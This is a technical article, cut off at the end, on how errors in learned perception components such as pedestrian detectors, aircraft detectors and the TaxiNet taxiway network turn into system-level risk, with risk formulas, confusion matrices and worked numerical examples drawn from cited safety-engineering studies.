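# How Uncertainty in an AI Component's Accuracy, Robustness and Bias Becomes Risk in the Whole System

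## Components, systems and the meaning of risk

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and large language models become learned components when someone builds them into a larger system. Developers usually test such a component by itself, counting how often its outputs match the known answers for a set of inputs. Harm comes from the larger system that acts on those outputs, such as a car, an infusion pump or a software agent. Working out how the component's errors lead to that harm requires reliability engineering and statistics as much as machine learning.

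In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera photographs the road and a detector marks any pedestrians in each picture. The detector is a neural network trained on labelled images, and it is the only learned component. A controller, which is ordinary software, uses the marked positions to work out whether the car is about to hit someone, and if so applies the brakes. The car then either stops in time or doesn't. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), a white paper on engineering with learned components, also uses emergency braking as its running example, partly because it is dangerous both to fail to brake for a pedestrian and to brake hard on a clear road with traffic behind.

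The detector is the component, and the system is the detector together with the camera, the controller, the brakes, the driver and the road with people on it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities for general-purpose AI, defines a system more narrowly, as one or more AI models, which turn inputs into outputs, joined to other parts such as a user interface or a content filter. That definition leaves out people and surroundings, although the survey treats interaction with users, tools and the rest of the world as part of safety. It also warns that evaluation results may depend heavily on the tools, memory and interfaces around the model, so the distinction between component and system matters for chatbots and agents as much as for cars.

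### Hazard, harm and the risk sum

A hazard is a state of the system from which harm can follow. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, describe how a hazard leads to harm. Any car in traffic could in principle hit a pedestrian. This hazard is latent until the car behaves wrongly near a pedestrian, for example by not slowing down, and it then becomes a hazardous event. Harm follows unless someone or something brings the event under control. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the wrong behaviour occurs, how much time the system spends in situations where that behaviour matters, and how often someone or something can still control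 the event.

System risk is the probability of harm from the whole system, weighted by how severe the harm is. Analysts often express it as expected harm, and Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, do the same in their account of the safety work behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. For a system with one learned component the expected harm per encounter is

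expected harm = Σ P(c) × P(s | c) × P(e | s, c) × H(s, e), summed over all c, s and e.

Here *c* is a condition of use, such as daylight or fog, *s* is the true state of the world, such as "pedestrian ahead", and *e* is the component's error, which can also be "no error". *H*(*s*, *e*) is the expected harm after the rest of the system, including the driver and the pedestrian, has responded. The vertical bar means "given", so P(*e* | *s*, *c*) is the probability of error *e* given state *s* and condition *c*.

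In terms of the path that Nolte and colleagues describe, the first two factors measure exposure, the third measures how often the component goes wrong, and *H* covers both control and severity. Because every factor except the third describes the roads, the people, the brakes and the speed of the car rather than the component, the same detector will carry a different risk in a delivery van that works at night than in a car used for school runs.

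In the sum, *H* does not depend on *c*, so any condition that changes the outcome of an error has to be included in *s*. For example, a wet road lengthens the braking distance however good the detector is, so "pedestrian ahead, road wet" and "pedestrian ahead, road dry" must be separate states. The sum also treats each encounter as a single event with a single error, while a real detector processes many pictures a second.

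Expected harm is also a compromise, because it can give the same figure to a frequent mild injury and a rare catastrophe. Analysts who care about the difference have to keep a separate sum for each class of severity. The definition of harm is debatable as well. Nolte and colleagues would widen it to include violations of things that people value, such as mobility and legality. Judging whether a system is safe also requires a threshold for acceptable risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies committee report that deals only with physical harm, defines a system as safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that setting. That level differs between, for example, a commercial flight and a military one.

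### Accuracy, robustness, bias and two kinds of uncertainty

The three properties that developers most often measure are all statements about P(*e* | *s*, *c*).

Accuracy is the share of a component's outputs that are correct on a stated set of inputs. It reduces the table of error probabilities to one number by averaging over the mix of conditions and states in the test set. That mix may not resemble the operational profile, the probability distribution of situations the system encounters in use.

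Robustness is how well the component keeps its accuracy when inputs are disturbed, manipulated or unlike the training data, so in the sum it is how P(*e* | *s*, *c*) changes with *c*. The National Academies use the word more narrowly, for accurate performance under a known range of disturbances. The wider sense is more useful here because many of the changes that matter were not listed beforehand.

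Bias has two senses that people easily confuse, and a detector can be biased in one sense without the other. Its errors may tend in one direction, as when it places every pedestrian a metre too far away, or they may affect one group more than others, as when it misses people in wheelchairs more often than people on foot.

Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in outcomes, such as whether a pedestrian steps into the lane on a particular journey or whether the brakes fail. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge that more evidence could reduce. Collecting more data does not, as Werling and colleagues point out, make a pedestrian less likely to appear, but it does tell engineers more about how often their sensor misses one. In their worked example, a sensor has missed none of 1,000 representative pedestrians, and they estimate its miss rate at 1 in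 1,002 rather than zero. The probabilities in the risk sum describe chance, while doubt about their values is epistemic.

The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less sharp than the definitions suggest. The National Academies class measurement noise as aleatory but advise engineers to check whether a better sensor would remove it. Werling and colleagues think the exact classification is not crucial, because probability theory can propagate both kinds into an estimate of risk.

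### A worked example: day and night

The numbers below are invented. In this example, every encounter involves a pedestrian in the car's path, harm occurs only if there is a miss, and each case of harm counts as one unit. False alarms are not included.

| | Share of encounters | Pedestrians missed | Misses that cause harm | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.000009 |
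| Night | 10% | 2% | 10% | 0.000200 |
| All | 100% | 0.29% | | 0.000209 |

The night row, for instance, is 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0002. The total is about two cases of harm in 10,000 encounters.

Now suppose an analyst has only the averages. The detector misses 0.29% of pedestrians overall, an accuracy of 99.71%. Averaged over encounters, the chance that a miss would cause harm is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. Multiplying the two rates gives a probability of harm of 0.000055 per encounter, but the true value is nearly four times as large. The missing 0.000154 is the covariance between the two rates, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Both are higher at night because darkness makes pedestrians harder to pick out in the camera image and hides them from the driver who might otherwise have braked.

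The mistake is easy to make because the multiplication resembles a correct rule. Rueß and Burton distinguish a fault, where the perception component does not meet its specification, from a failure, where the whole system does not act safely. If perception faults are the only cause of failure, the probability of failure equals the probability of a fault times the probability of failure given a fault. This rule holds here if the second factor is averaged over the faults that actually occur. Night accounts for a tenth of the encounters but 69% of the misses, so the harm rate among actual misses is 7.2%, and 0.29% × 7.2% again gives 0.000209. The 1.9% figure would apply to a detector with the same miss rate by day and night.

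The product of the averages can also overstate the risk. If the harm rates are reversed, so that 10% of misses cause harm by day and 1% by night, the true risk is 0.00011, while the product is 0.00026. An analyst who doesn't know where the misses occur cannot tell whether the product is too high or too low.

### Why the factors are hard to know

For conventional parts, engineers can often get the values for such a sum from written specifications and failure records. The National Academies give several reasons why this is difficult for learned components, in a report that describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024.

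A learned component has no complete specification. Each part of a traditional design comes with a written description of what it must do. For a learned component, the training examples serve as the specification, because nobody can define in terms of pixels what makes an image contain a car. The National Academies conclude that such a specification will always have gaps, because no one can collect an example of every camera image combined with every reading from the car's other sensors. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input between training examples will produce an output between their labels, which is not true of some learning methods. A component can also learn the wrong thing from its examples. One system trained to distinguish bears from dogs identified bears mainly by the snow in the background. The labels can also be wrong, because the people who add them sometimes put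 the box around a pedestrian in the wrong place or leave it out.

The finished network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters, and engineers cannot yet identify gaps in coverage by inspecting them. They have to test the network instead, but a test set drawn from the same snowy photographs would not expose the problem with the bears.

A learned component may not be able to meet a requirement every time, even one that is easy to write down. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre along the road. They write that current perception systems cannot do this with probability 1, and that heavy testing will always turn up violations. Engineers following ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in vehicle electronics, are expected to resolve every error they identify. This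 is difficult to apply to a part that has no broken wire or programming mistake but still gets a small share of cases wrong.

That share is large by the standards of safety engineering. The National Academies compare the 97.0% accuracy of a leading classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion), which they give as a common baseline for a safety-critical system. The classifier's 3% error rate is thirty million times that baseline. The comparison is rough, since the classifier's rate counts wrong labels per photograph, safety standards usually count dangerous failures per hour or per demand, and most wrong labels would never hurt anyone. Even so, the gap is too large to treat the classifier as if it never erred, as conventional analysis habitually treats well-made parts. The committee concludes that existing learning methods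 cannot close the gap by themselves, so the surrounding system has to reach a target that the component cannot.

Training also tends to put errors where they do more harm. A learning algorithm normally minimises the average error over its training data, and the National Academies observe that it does so by accepting worse performance on rare cases in return for better performance on common ones. In the invented example, that means worse performance at night, where 96% of the risk lies. The National Academies recommend setting separate error targets for different scenarios, with the strictest where the harm would be worst.

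Risk is hardest to estimate when it comes from a factor the analyst left out. Roads and hospitals are what the National Academies call open worlds, where a system will meet objects, vehicles or diseases that nobody foresaw, even while it is working within its intended limits. The calculated risk leaves out these unforeseen conditions, so the real risk may be much higher. Ideally the component would flag unfamiliar inputs, but a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate the classes in its training data, so it can mistake an object that is new in some other respect for a known one. Engineers can measure how well a novelty detector works on novelties held back for testing, but the result is valid only if future surprises resemble those, which no one can check before the system is in use.

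When an attacker chooses the inputs, nobody can estimate P(*c*) by observing how often *c* occurs in ordinary traffic. In one demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after the image was altered by a change too faint for a person to notice.

Methods for linking a component's measurements to the system's risk are recent. Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* that no earlier work had estimated the uncertainty of a whole AI-augmented system from errors passing down its pipeline. That may be slightly overstated, since Rueß and Burton had sketched such a calculation two years earlier, though only for a single faulty perception unit. Standards have a similar gap. ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle guidance on AI, starts from error-rate targets that someone has already derived from the vehicle's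 acceptable risk and assigned to the learned component. Werling and colleagues, who are arguing for their own framework, object that existing standards do not explain how to derive these targets for cars that drive without constant supervision.

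## Accuracy: why an error rate is not an accident rate

Two detectors can make mistakes at nearly the same rate and lead to very different numbers of accidents. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to find other aircraft in images from an aeroplane's camera, so that a controller could climb or descend to avoid them. Their ordinary networks had an average precision of 0.78 (78% of the detections were real aircraft) and a recall of 0.38 (they found 38% of the aircraft in the images). Networks trained to account for the consequences of errors scored 0.79 and 0.39, but led to 37% fewer near mid-air collisions in simulated encounters than the ordinary ones.

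The scores hardly differ because the test images placed the other aircraft at random across the camera's view. A miss in a harmless position lowers recall as much as a miss just before a collision. Recall averages the risk sum's error probability P(*e* | *s*, *c*) over the states in the test set and leaves out its other term, *H*(*s*, *e*), the harm from each error.

### What makes an error dangerous

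For the aircraft, the damage a miss does depends largely on how much time is left. The controller climbs or descends at 8 metres per second, and Corso and colleagues count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally. If both are at the same height, the aircraft with the camera needs a little over six seconds to get 50 metres above or below the other. Misses do the most damage when there is just enough time to get out of the way. A miss half a minute before the aircraft meet matters little because the network will get many more images before the controller has to act, and so does a miss two seconds before, because by then it is too late to avoid the other aircraft.

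The direction and size of an error also matter, which is easier to see in another, simpler system that Corso and colleagues tested. A camera films a pendulum balanced upright on its pivot, a network estimates the pendulum's angle and speed from two successive images, and a controller applies a torque (a twisting force) to stop it falling. The table applies their controller's formula to several estimates of the angle of a stationary pendulum whose true angle is 0.20 radians, about 11 degrees from upright. Gravity tips the pendulum with a torque of 0.99 newton-metres, so the controller must push back with more than that.

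| Estimated angle (radians) | Error | Torque applied (newton-metres) | Enough to right the pendulum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +0.20 | 2.00 (the maximum) | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.09 | Yes |
| 0.19 | −0.01 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.82 | No |
| 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | No |

An overestimate of 0.20 still sends the pendulum back towards upright, while an underestimate of the same size lets it fall. Mean squared error, the usual training target for such a network, penalises both equally. It also penalises the overestimate of 0.20 sixteen times as much as the underestimate of 0.05, although only the underestimate makes the controller push too weakly. A run of underestimates can topple the pendulum, but one bad estimate need not, because the controller gets a new estimate every 0.05 seconds.

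### The risk function

Corso and colleagues quantify these differences with a risk function, ρ(*s*, ε), which is the risk of making perception error ε in state *s*. It takes the place of *H* in the risk sum, but includes consequences over many time steps.

They begin by replacing the network with an error model, π(ε | *s*), which gives the probability of each error in each state. For the aircraft, they estimated these probabilities by running the ordinary network on 10,000 images and recording where it missed. (A confusion matrix can supply such probabilities too.)

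They then treat the system as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and on the move that someone makes there. The moves are usually the choices of a decision-maker. Here each move is a perception error. If the true state is *s*, the controller *g* receives the estimate *s* + ε and responds with *g*(*s* + ε), and the probability of reaching the next state *s*′ is

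T(*s*′ | *s*, *g*(*s* + ε)).

Each run also needs a cost. For the pendulum it is the size of the lean after 20 steps. For the aircraft it is 150 minus the vertical separation in metres at the moment when they lose horizontal separation, so a direct hit costs 150. The expected future cost of an error is

Q(*s*, ε) = E[total cost from now on, given error ε now and later errors drawn from π].

The calculation works backwards from the last step, where the cost of every state is known. One step earlier, the cost of an error is the average cost of the states it could lead to, and so on back to the start. Corso and colleagues calculate the whole distribution of costs this way as well as the average, because an average can hide rare but very high costs.

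Suppose one error always costs 10, while another costs 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected cost of 10. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes them by averaging only the worst 1 − α of outcomes. With α = 0.9, this is the worst tenth, and the CVaR is 10 for the first error and 100 for the second. With α = 0, CVaR equals the expected cost, and as α approaches 1, it approaches the cost of the worst case. The risk function ρ is the CVaR of the future cost. Corso and colleagues chose it mainly because the error model describes a network that nobody has trained yet, and the trained network may behave worse than the model predicts.

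They use the risk function in training in two ways. One is to add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ordinary error + λ × ρ(*s*, estimate − *s*),

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The other is to collect more training images of the states where mistakes matter, using the weight

*w*(*s*) = max ρ(*s*, ε) − ρ(*s*, 0),

which is the gap between the worst possible error and no error at all. This weight is different from the danger of the state itself. A pendulum that is already falling too fast to save is in great danger, but its weight is close to zero because a perfect estimate would not help, and more training images of that state would be wasted.

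### What the experiments found

In the pendulum test, a run failed when the pendulum leaned more than 45 degrees. A network trained on 10,000 images with ordinary squared error kept the pendulum up for an average of 234 steps out of 500. Training on the same images with the risk penalty raised the average to 492. Corso and colleagues then trained networks on only 50 images. Spreading the images evenly over the possible states kept the pendulum up for 152 steps on average, while choosing them by weight kept it up for all 500 steps in every trial.

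Those figures are the best results from five settings of α. The other settings gave between 391 and 489 steps with the risk penalty, and between 273 and 438 with the chosen images. All of them beat the ordinary network, but performance fell when α became too large. Corso and colleagues suspect that if the calculation always assumes the worst outcome, few states appear to be worth saving, so training puts little weight on accuracy in any state.

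The aircraft test used 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision without avoiding action. Choosing the training images by risk cut the number of near collisions by 33%. The risk penalty alone helped only slightly, and the two together gave the 37% reduction. Most of the gain therefore came from showing the network more situations in which a detection could still change the outcome. Precision did not fall, so the gain did not come simply from reporting aircraft more often.

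The aircraft calculation assumes that false alarms waste effort but never raise the risk of collision. That may be reasonable for a needless climb in an empty sky, but it would be wrong for the emergency-braking car, because braking on a false alarm can cause a rear-end crash. The method also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the modelled state. Glare that hides an aircraft in one image will probably hide it in the next, but a model whose states don't include glare will treat the two misses as independent.

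### Measuring consequence without a controller

A risk function requires a model of the controller and the surroundings, which a team working on a detector may not have. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard a car would have to brake because of each error. If the object ahead keeps a constant speed, the braking needed is

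*a* = Δ*v*² / (2 × (*R* − Δ*v* × *t*)),

where Δ*v* is the closing speed, *R* the distance and *t* the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For a car moving at 10 metres per second towards a parked vehicle, this gives 1.1 m/s² at 50 metres and 7.1 m/s² at 10 metres. Recall counts both misses equally. Kaul and colleagues class the first as safe, because it is below 2 m/s², and the second as imminent, because it is above 6.

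A missed object's score is the highest braking demand during the miss. A phantom object's score is the average braking demand multiplied by the time the phantom persists, which gives the speed a car would lose for no reason. These scores can reverse a comparison based on counts. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, the detection system CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than another system, AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but would have caused less needless loss of speed because its phantoms didn't last as long. On a second collection, Argoverse 2, CenterPoint produced more phantom cars and would also have caused more needless loss of speed.

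Between 70% and 84% of the objects missed on nuScenes fell in the safe class, depending on the detection system and the type of vehicle. Kaul and colleagues treat their counts of imminent misses as upper bounds because of how they choose which objects to score. They draw a growing ellipse around each vehicle to cover the places it could reach with ordinary acceleration or steering, and score any object whose ellipse overlaps the car's own within five seconds. The ellipses don't account for lanes, so an oncoming car on the far side of the road can count as a vehicle straight ahead. About 90% of the missed cars they rated critical or worse were outside the car's path, at median sideways distances of more than 20 metres.

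The number of dangerous misses therefore depends heavily on this filter. It keeps 98% of missed objects, while a stricter test, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, keeps 2%. Using the stricter test reduces the number of critical and imminent misses from 2,946 to 47. That figure may be too low, because the stricter test can overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause.

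The safe class may also be too large, because the recorded car was not acting on the detector's output. In one example, a detection system misses the vehicle ahead for about 16 seconds, and the braking demand peaks at 2.4 m/s² and then falls to zero as both vehicles come to a stop. A car that relied on the detector might have kept going. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors worth investigating, but say the scores cannot replace tests in which the car acts on what it detects.

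Braking demand also leaves out who would be hurt. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a measure of how close a collision is by its likely severity, estimated from statistical models of real crashes. For pedestrians, severity depends on the car's speed and the person's age. In one scenario, the detector never reports a vehicle approaching from the left. Over 28 frames, the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, a standard combination of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. This scenario is an illustration, because the misses were created with artificial sensor models. The paper reports that conventional scores and safety agree in most scenarios. Its formula also gives the worst object sixteen times the weight of an ordinary one, so that one dangerous miss can outweigh several good detections.

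### The same failure on different roads

The consequence of an error also depends on where a car spends its time. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled a car that moves at random between eight situations. The situations differ in whether the car is at an intersection or on the road between intersections, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these situations.

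In one set of calculations, the perception system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking a hazard at first. It always detects the hazard after a short delay, but that may be too late. The rest of the car works perfectly if the hazard is detected at once. After 9,100 hours of driving, the probability of a serious accident was about 0.001, and that of a minor one was 0.0012. Reducing the probability of overlooking a hazard by a factor of ten reduced both accident probabilities by the same factor.

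Popov and colleagues then allowed the failure in only one situation at a time. The same failure probability added more risk on open road than at intersections when cars were moving fast, but more at intersections when they were moving slowly. Exposure probably explains much of the high-speed result, because cars in the recordings went directly from fast driving to fast braking 2,870 times on open road and only twice inside an intersection. On these figures, a developer with one perception system to improve would start with fast driving on open road.

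That advice depends on which accidents the model includes. The model covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles and assumes that low-speed collisions cause no serious injury. A model that included pedestrians could easily rank slow intersections higher.

### How well offline accuracy predicts driving

Engineers would not need any of these weights if a more accurate component always made the system safer. Researchers can check whether it does by measuring models' accuracy offline, on recorded data, and then driving with the same models in closed loop, where each output affects the model's next input.

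*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of whether networks with lower steering error drive better. It trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator and compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with its success in reaching destinations. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between squared error and success had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Their errors could still be similar because a large mistake during a short turn barely changes an average over hours of driving.

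Adding recordings from two side-facing cameras to the test raised the correlation to 0.77, probably because they showed the network views like those from a car that has drifted off course. Without the extra cameras, scoring only whether the network chose left, right or straight on raised it to 0.65. Weighting each error by the car's speed to account for consequences did not help.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested longer routes and more kinds of failure, and found that simple measures correlated even more weakly with driving performance than in earlier studies. Their own measure gives more weight to errors on images where the network's answer was uncertain, and it improved on the best earlier measure by 13%. They measured this uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and recording how much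 its answers varied.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for whole driving systems. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the recorded reference path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score. A negative correlation is expected, since a larger distance should mean worse driving, but one this weak could easily be chance. A combined score that includes safety rules, covering collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, did better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

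The collision part of that combined score had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, which left little variation to correlate with anything, so the lower figure does not show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress. The driving score is also a poor measure of harm. It falls by half when the car hits a pedestrian and by 30% when it runs a red light, so running two red lights lowers the score slightly more than hitting a person.

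One system, SafeDrive, had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also write that the scoring rules used for this comparison record slow driving separately, so the explanation is doubtful. The 0.90 is a rough figure, because it is based on only eight systems and the same system's scores can vary by about five points between runs.

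The strongest evidence that ordinary accuracy measures predict how a whole system performs comes from object detectors. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 detectors in simulated driving and found that every offline measure correlated highly with the driving results. Measures designed around the effect on the car's planner did slightly worse than measures based on precision, which suggests that weighting errors by their consequences does not always improve a prediction.

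The results are compatible if the detectors differed enough in overall quality, since a much better detector will usually be better in dangerous situations too. Accuracy is least informative when the candidates are similar, as they were in the aircraft experiment, or when averaging hides the rare mistakes that cause crashes, as it did for Codevilla's two networks. The 2023 paper recommends the offline measures for rough comparisons and quick tests of ideas.

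### Do the weights survive a change of controller?

A consequence weight can reflect the controller and the simulator as much as the error. The risk function depends on the controller *g* by definition. An aircraft that climbed at 16 metres per second would need about three seconds to gain 50 metres instead of six, so the misses that matter most would occur closer to the collision. A pendulum controller that pushed harder would tolerate the underestimate of 0.05 radians. Corso and colleagues used the same controller to calculate the weights and to test the networks, with straight, nearly head-on encounters around a single airport. Their 37% reduction applies to that setup, and other aircraft could gain more or less.

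The simulator can even reverse a result. *iPad* (2025), a paper on a driving system of that name, compares 20 versions saved at different points in training. Versions with better offline collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. The paper suggests this may be because the offline test replays recorded traffic, which does not react when the car does something new. Scores also depend on the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues cite one driving system that scores 65.89 under one set of rules and 73.86 under another, which treats slow driving separately and allows more time.

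This is a good reason to distrust a weight taken from someone else's system, but not a reason to prefer plain accuracy, which gives every error the same weight. Equal weights are also an assumption about consequences, and a wrong one for almost any controller. Some of what the weights capture comes from physics and will carry over between systems. A car needs more room to stop at higher speed whichever software operates the brakes, so Kaul and colleagues can calculate braking demand without a planner. Without one, though, they can't know whether the car would actually brake, or whether the object was ever in its way.

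If a team has a model of its controller, keeping the weights up to date may take little computing time. Corso and colleagues calculated the cost distributions for the aircraft in under ten seconds on one desktop processor, while training each detector took about eleven hours. But their method divides each variable into a grid, which is practical for the aircraft model because it has only a handful of variables. City traffic has far too many, and Corso and colleagues leave the approximations that larger problems would need to future work.

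## Feedback: when errors change what the component sees next

In a closed loop, a component affects its own future inputs. If a network estimates that a car is too far left, the controller steers right, and the next camera image shows the road from further right.

The feedback loop is another reason an error rate per image does not give an accident rate per journey. The next image may reveal the error, so that the controller corrects it. The error may persist because the glare or dirt that caused it is still there. It may also move the vehicle into a position where the network makes more errors.

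### An aircraft on a taxiway

TaxiNet is a neural network for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a single camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle, and a controller steers based on these estimates. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated how likely such an aircraft is to fail, either by moving more than 8 metres from the line, which takes it off the taxiway, or by turning more than 35 degrees, which would make it difficult to manoeuvre.

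Nobody can write down a formula for every image the camera might take, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They first sorted the network's estimates into five positions (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and three headings (left, straight and right). They then ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers and counted the results in confusion matrices. This is the one for heading, with each count's share of its row in brackets:

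| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 2,010 (0.957) | 91 (0.043) | 0 (0) |
| Straight | 7,035 | 2,139 (0.304) | 4,748 (0.675) | 148 (0.021) |
| Right | 1,972 | 211 (0.107) | 744 (0.377) | 1,017 (0.516) |

Each row becomes a set of transition probabilities. When the aircraft is heading straight, for example, the model assumes that the network will report "left" with probability 2,139/7,035, or 0.304. The same division gives the probabilities for position. These are the three rows that the calculation below needs:

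| True position | Images | Read as left | Read as centre | Read as right | Read as far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4,084 | 0.010 | 0.842 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Right | 3,304 | 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.658 | 0.002 |
| Far right | 629 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.404 | 0.356 |

Overall, the network puts the aircraft in the correct position category in 62% of images and the correct heading category in 70%. Both averages, unlike the rows, depend on the test set's mix of images. This difference matters in a closed loop because the aircraft's own movements determine how much time it spends in each position.

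If the aircraft appears to be on the line, the controller turns it to correct any heading error. If the aircraft appears to be off to one side, the controller turns it back towards the line, unless it already appears to be heading that way, in which case the controller keeps it straight.

The last part of the model describes how the aircraft moves. A right turn from a straight heading leaves the aircraft heading right and one position further right. If it then goes straight, it moves another position to the right. If it turns left instead, it straightens, and if it makes a second right turn, it exceeds the heading limit.

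Together, these parts form a Markov chain, which is like the decision process in the aircraft-avoidance study but without a choice of actions. Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed it with PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from many simulated runs. They wrote the controller and the movement rules themselves, so their results describe a simplified aircraft that uses Boeing's network, not Boeing's full system.

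### Two steps by hand

The following is a calculation from the paper's figures. The aircraft starts on the centre line with a straight heading, so the correct decision is to go straight. The controller turns right instead if the network reports "centre, heading left", or if it reports "left" for position and anything except "right" for heading:

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266.

The aircraft is now right of centre and heading right. Another right turn takes it over the heading limit. The same two kinds of report cause that turn, but their probabilities now come from different rows:

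0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.037.

Multiplying the two (before rounding) gives 0.0098, so about one run in a hundred exceeds the heading limit within two steps. Two left turns would also exceed it, but they add only 0.000005 to the probability because the network almost never misclassifies a left heading.

An analyst who used the first step's probability twice would get 0.266 × 0.266, or 0.071, which is seven times too high. The network is much less likely to report "heading left" when the aircraft is heading right, so it usually doesn't repeat its mistake on the second image. In 76% of cases the controller then turns left and straightens the aircraft.

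In the remaining 20% the controller goes straight, and the aircraft drifts to the far right while still heading right. The next table compares the three states, again using the paper's figures.

| True state | Both readings correct | Controller decides correctly | Failure at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, heading straight | 57% | 61% | 0% |
| Right, heading right | 34% | 76% | 3.7% |
| Far right, heading right | 18% | 80% | 19.7% |

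The network becomes less accurate as the aircraft moves away from the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this is because its training images mostly showed aircraft on the line. But the controller makes more correct decisions, because "right" and "far right" both require a left turn, so confusing them doesn't change the decision. The risk of failure still rises, because an aircraft at the far right leaves the taxiway if it goes straight. Neither the network's accuracy nor the share of correct decisions measures how much room for error is left. The chance of drifting off the taxiway in this way within three steps is about 0.009.

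These figures are less precise than they look. The products above assume that errors in position and heading are independent of each other within an image, although a blurred image could easily cause both. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that a single confusion matrix for the pair would be more exact. The zeros also mean only that an error was not observed. The network never reported "right" in 2,101 images of a left heading, so the model treats that error as impossible. The paper also calculates confidence intervals and tests a guard that rejects doubtful images, but the chain still assumes that bright and dark images appear in the same proportions as in the test set.

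### Errors that last several frames

Like Corso and colleagues' model of the aircraft detector, the chain treats errors as independent from one image to the next. At each step, it draws a new reading from the row for the current state, as if the image were a random photograph of an aircraft in that position.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car hits the pedestrian if the detector misses all five frames in which braking would still help. If misses are independent, the probability is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that after each missed frame there is a 90% chance of missing the next one too, so that a miss lasts ten frames on average. The detector still misses 1% of all frames, but the probability of missing all five is now

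0.01 × 0.9⁴ = 0.0066,

or about one in 150. No test that counts errors on separate images can tell these two detectors apart.

Persistence can also make a system safer. If a single false alarm makes the car brake, independent false alarms in 1% of frames cause about ten episodes of needless braking in every 1,000 frames. If false alarms still occur in 1% of frames but last ten frames on average, the car brakes needlessly only about once, though for longer. An analyst therefore has to know how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate to tell whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk.

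The taxiway model underestimates the two-step risk. Its row for "right, heading right" is an average over all the test images of those states, but an aircraft that has just reached one of them by mistake is more likely than average to be in conditions where the network misreads images. If one in ten of the misreadings behind the first right turn continues into the next image and causes a second right turn, the two-step risk becomes 0.266 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.037), or 0.035, more than three times the original figure.

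Some errors are long, such as the 16-second miss in Kaul and colleagues' study. To estimate how often this happens, engineers need to count how often one error follows another in labelled sequences of images.

### When the network does the steering

TaxiNet only estimates where the aircraft is. In other systems, a network chooses the actions, and it may learn to do so by imitation learning, from recordings of an expert such as a human driver or a planning program. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the developer trains the network to predict the expert's action from each observation, as one would train an image classifier.

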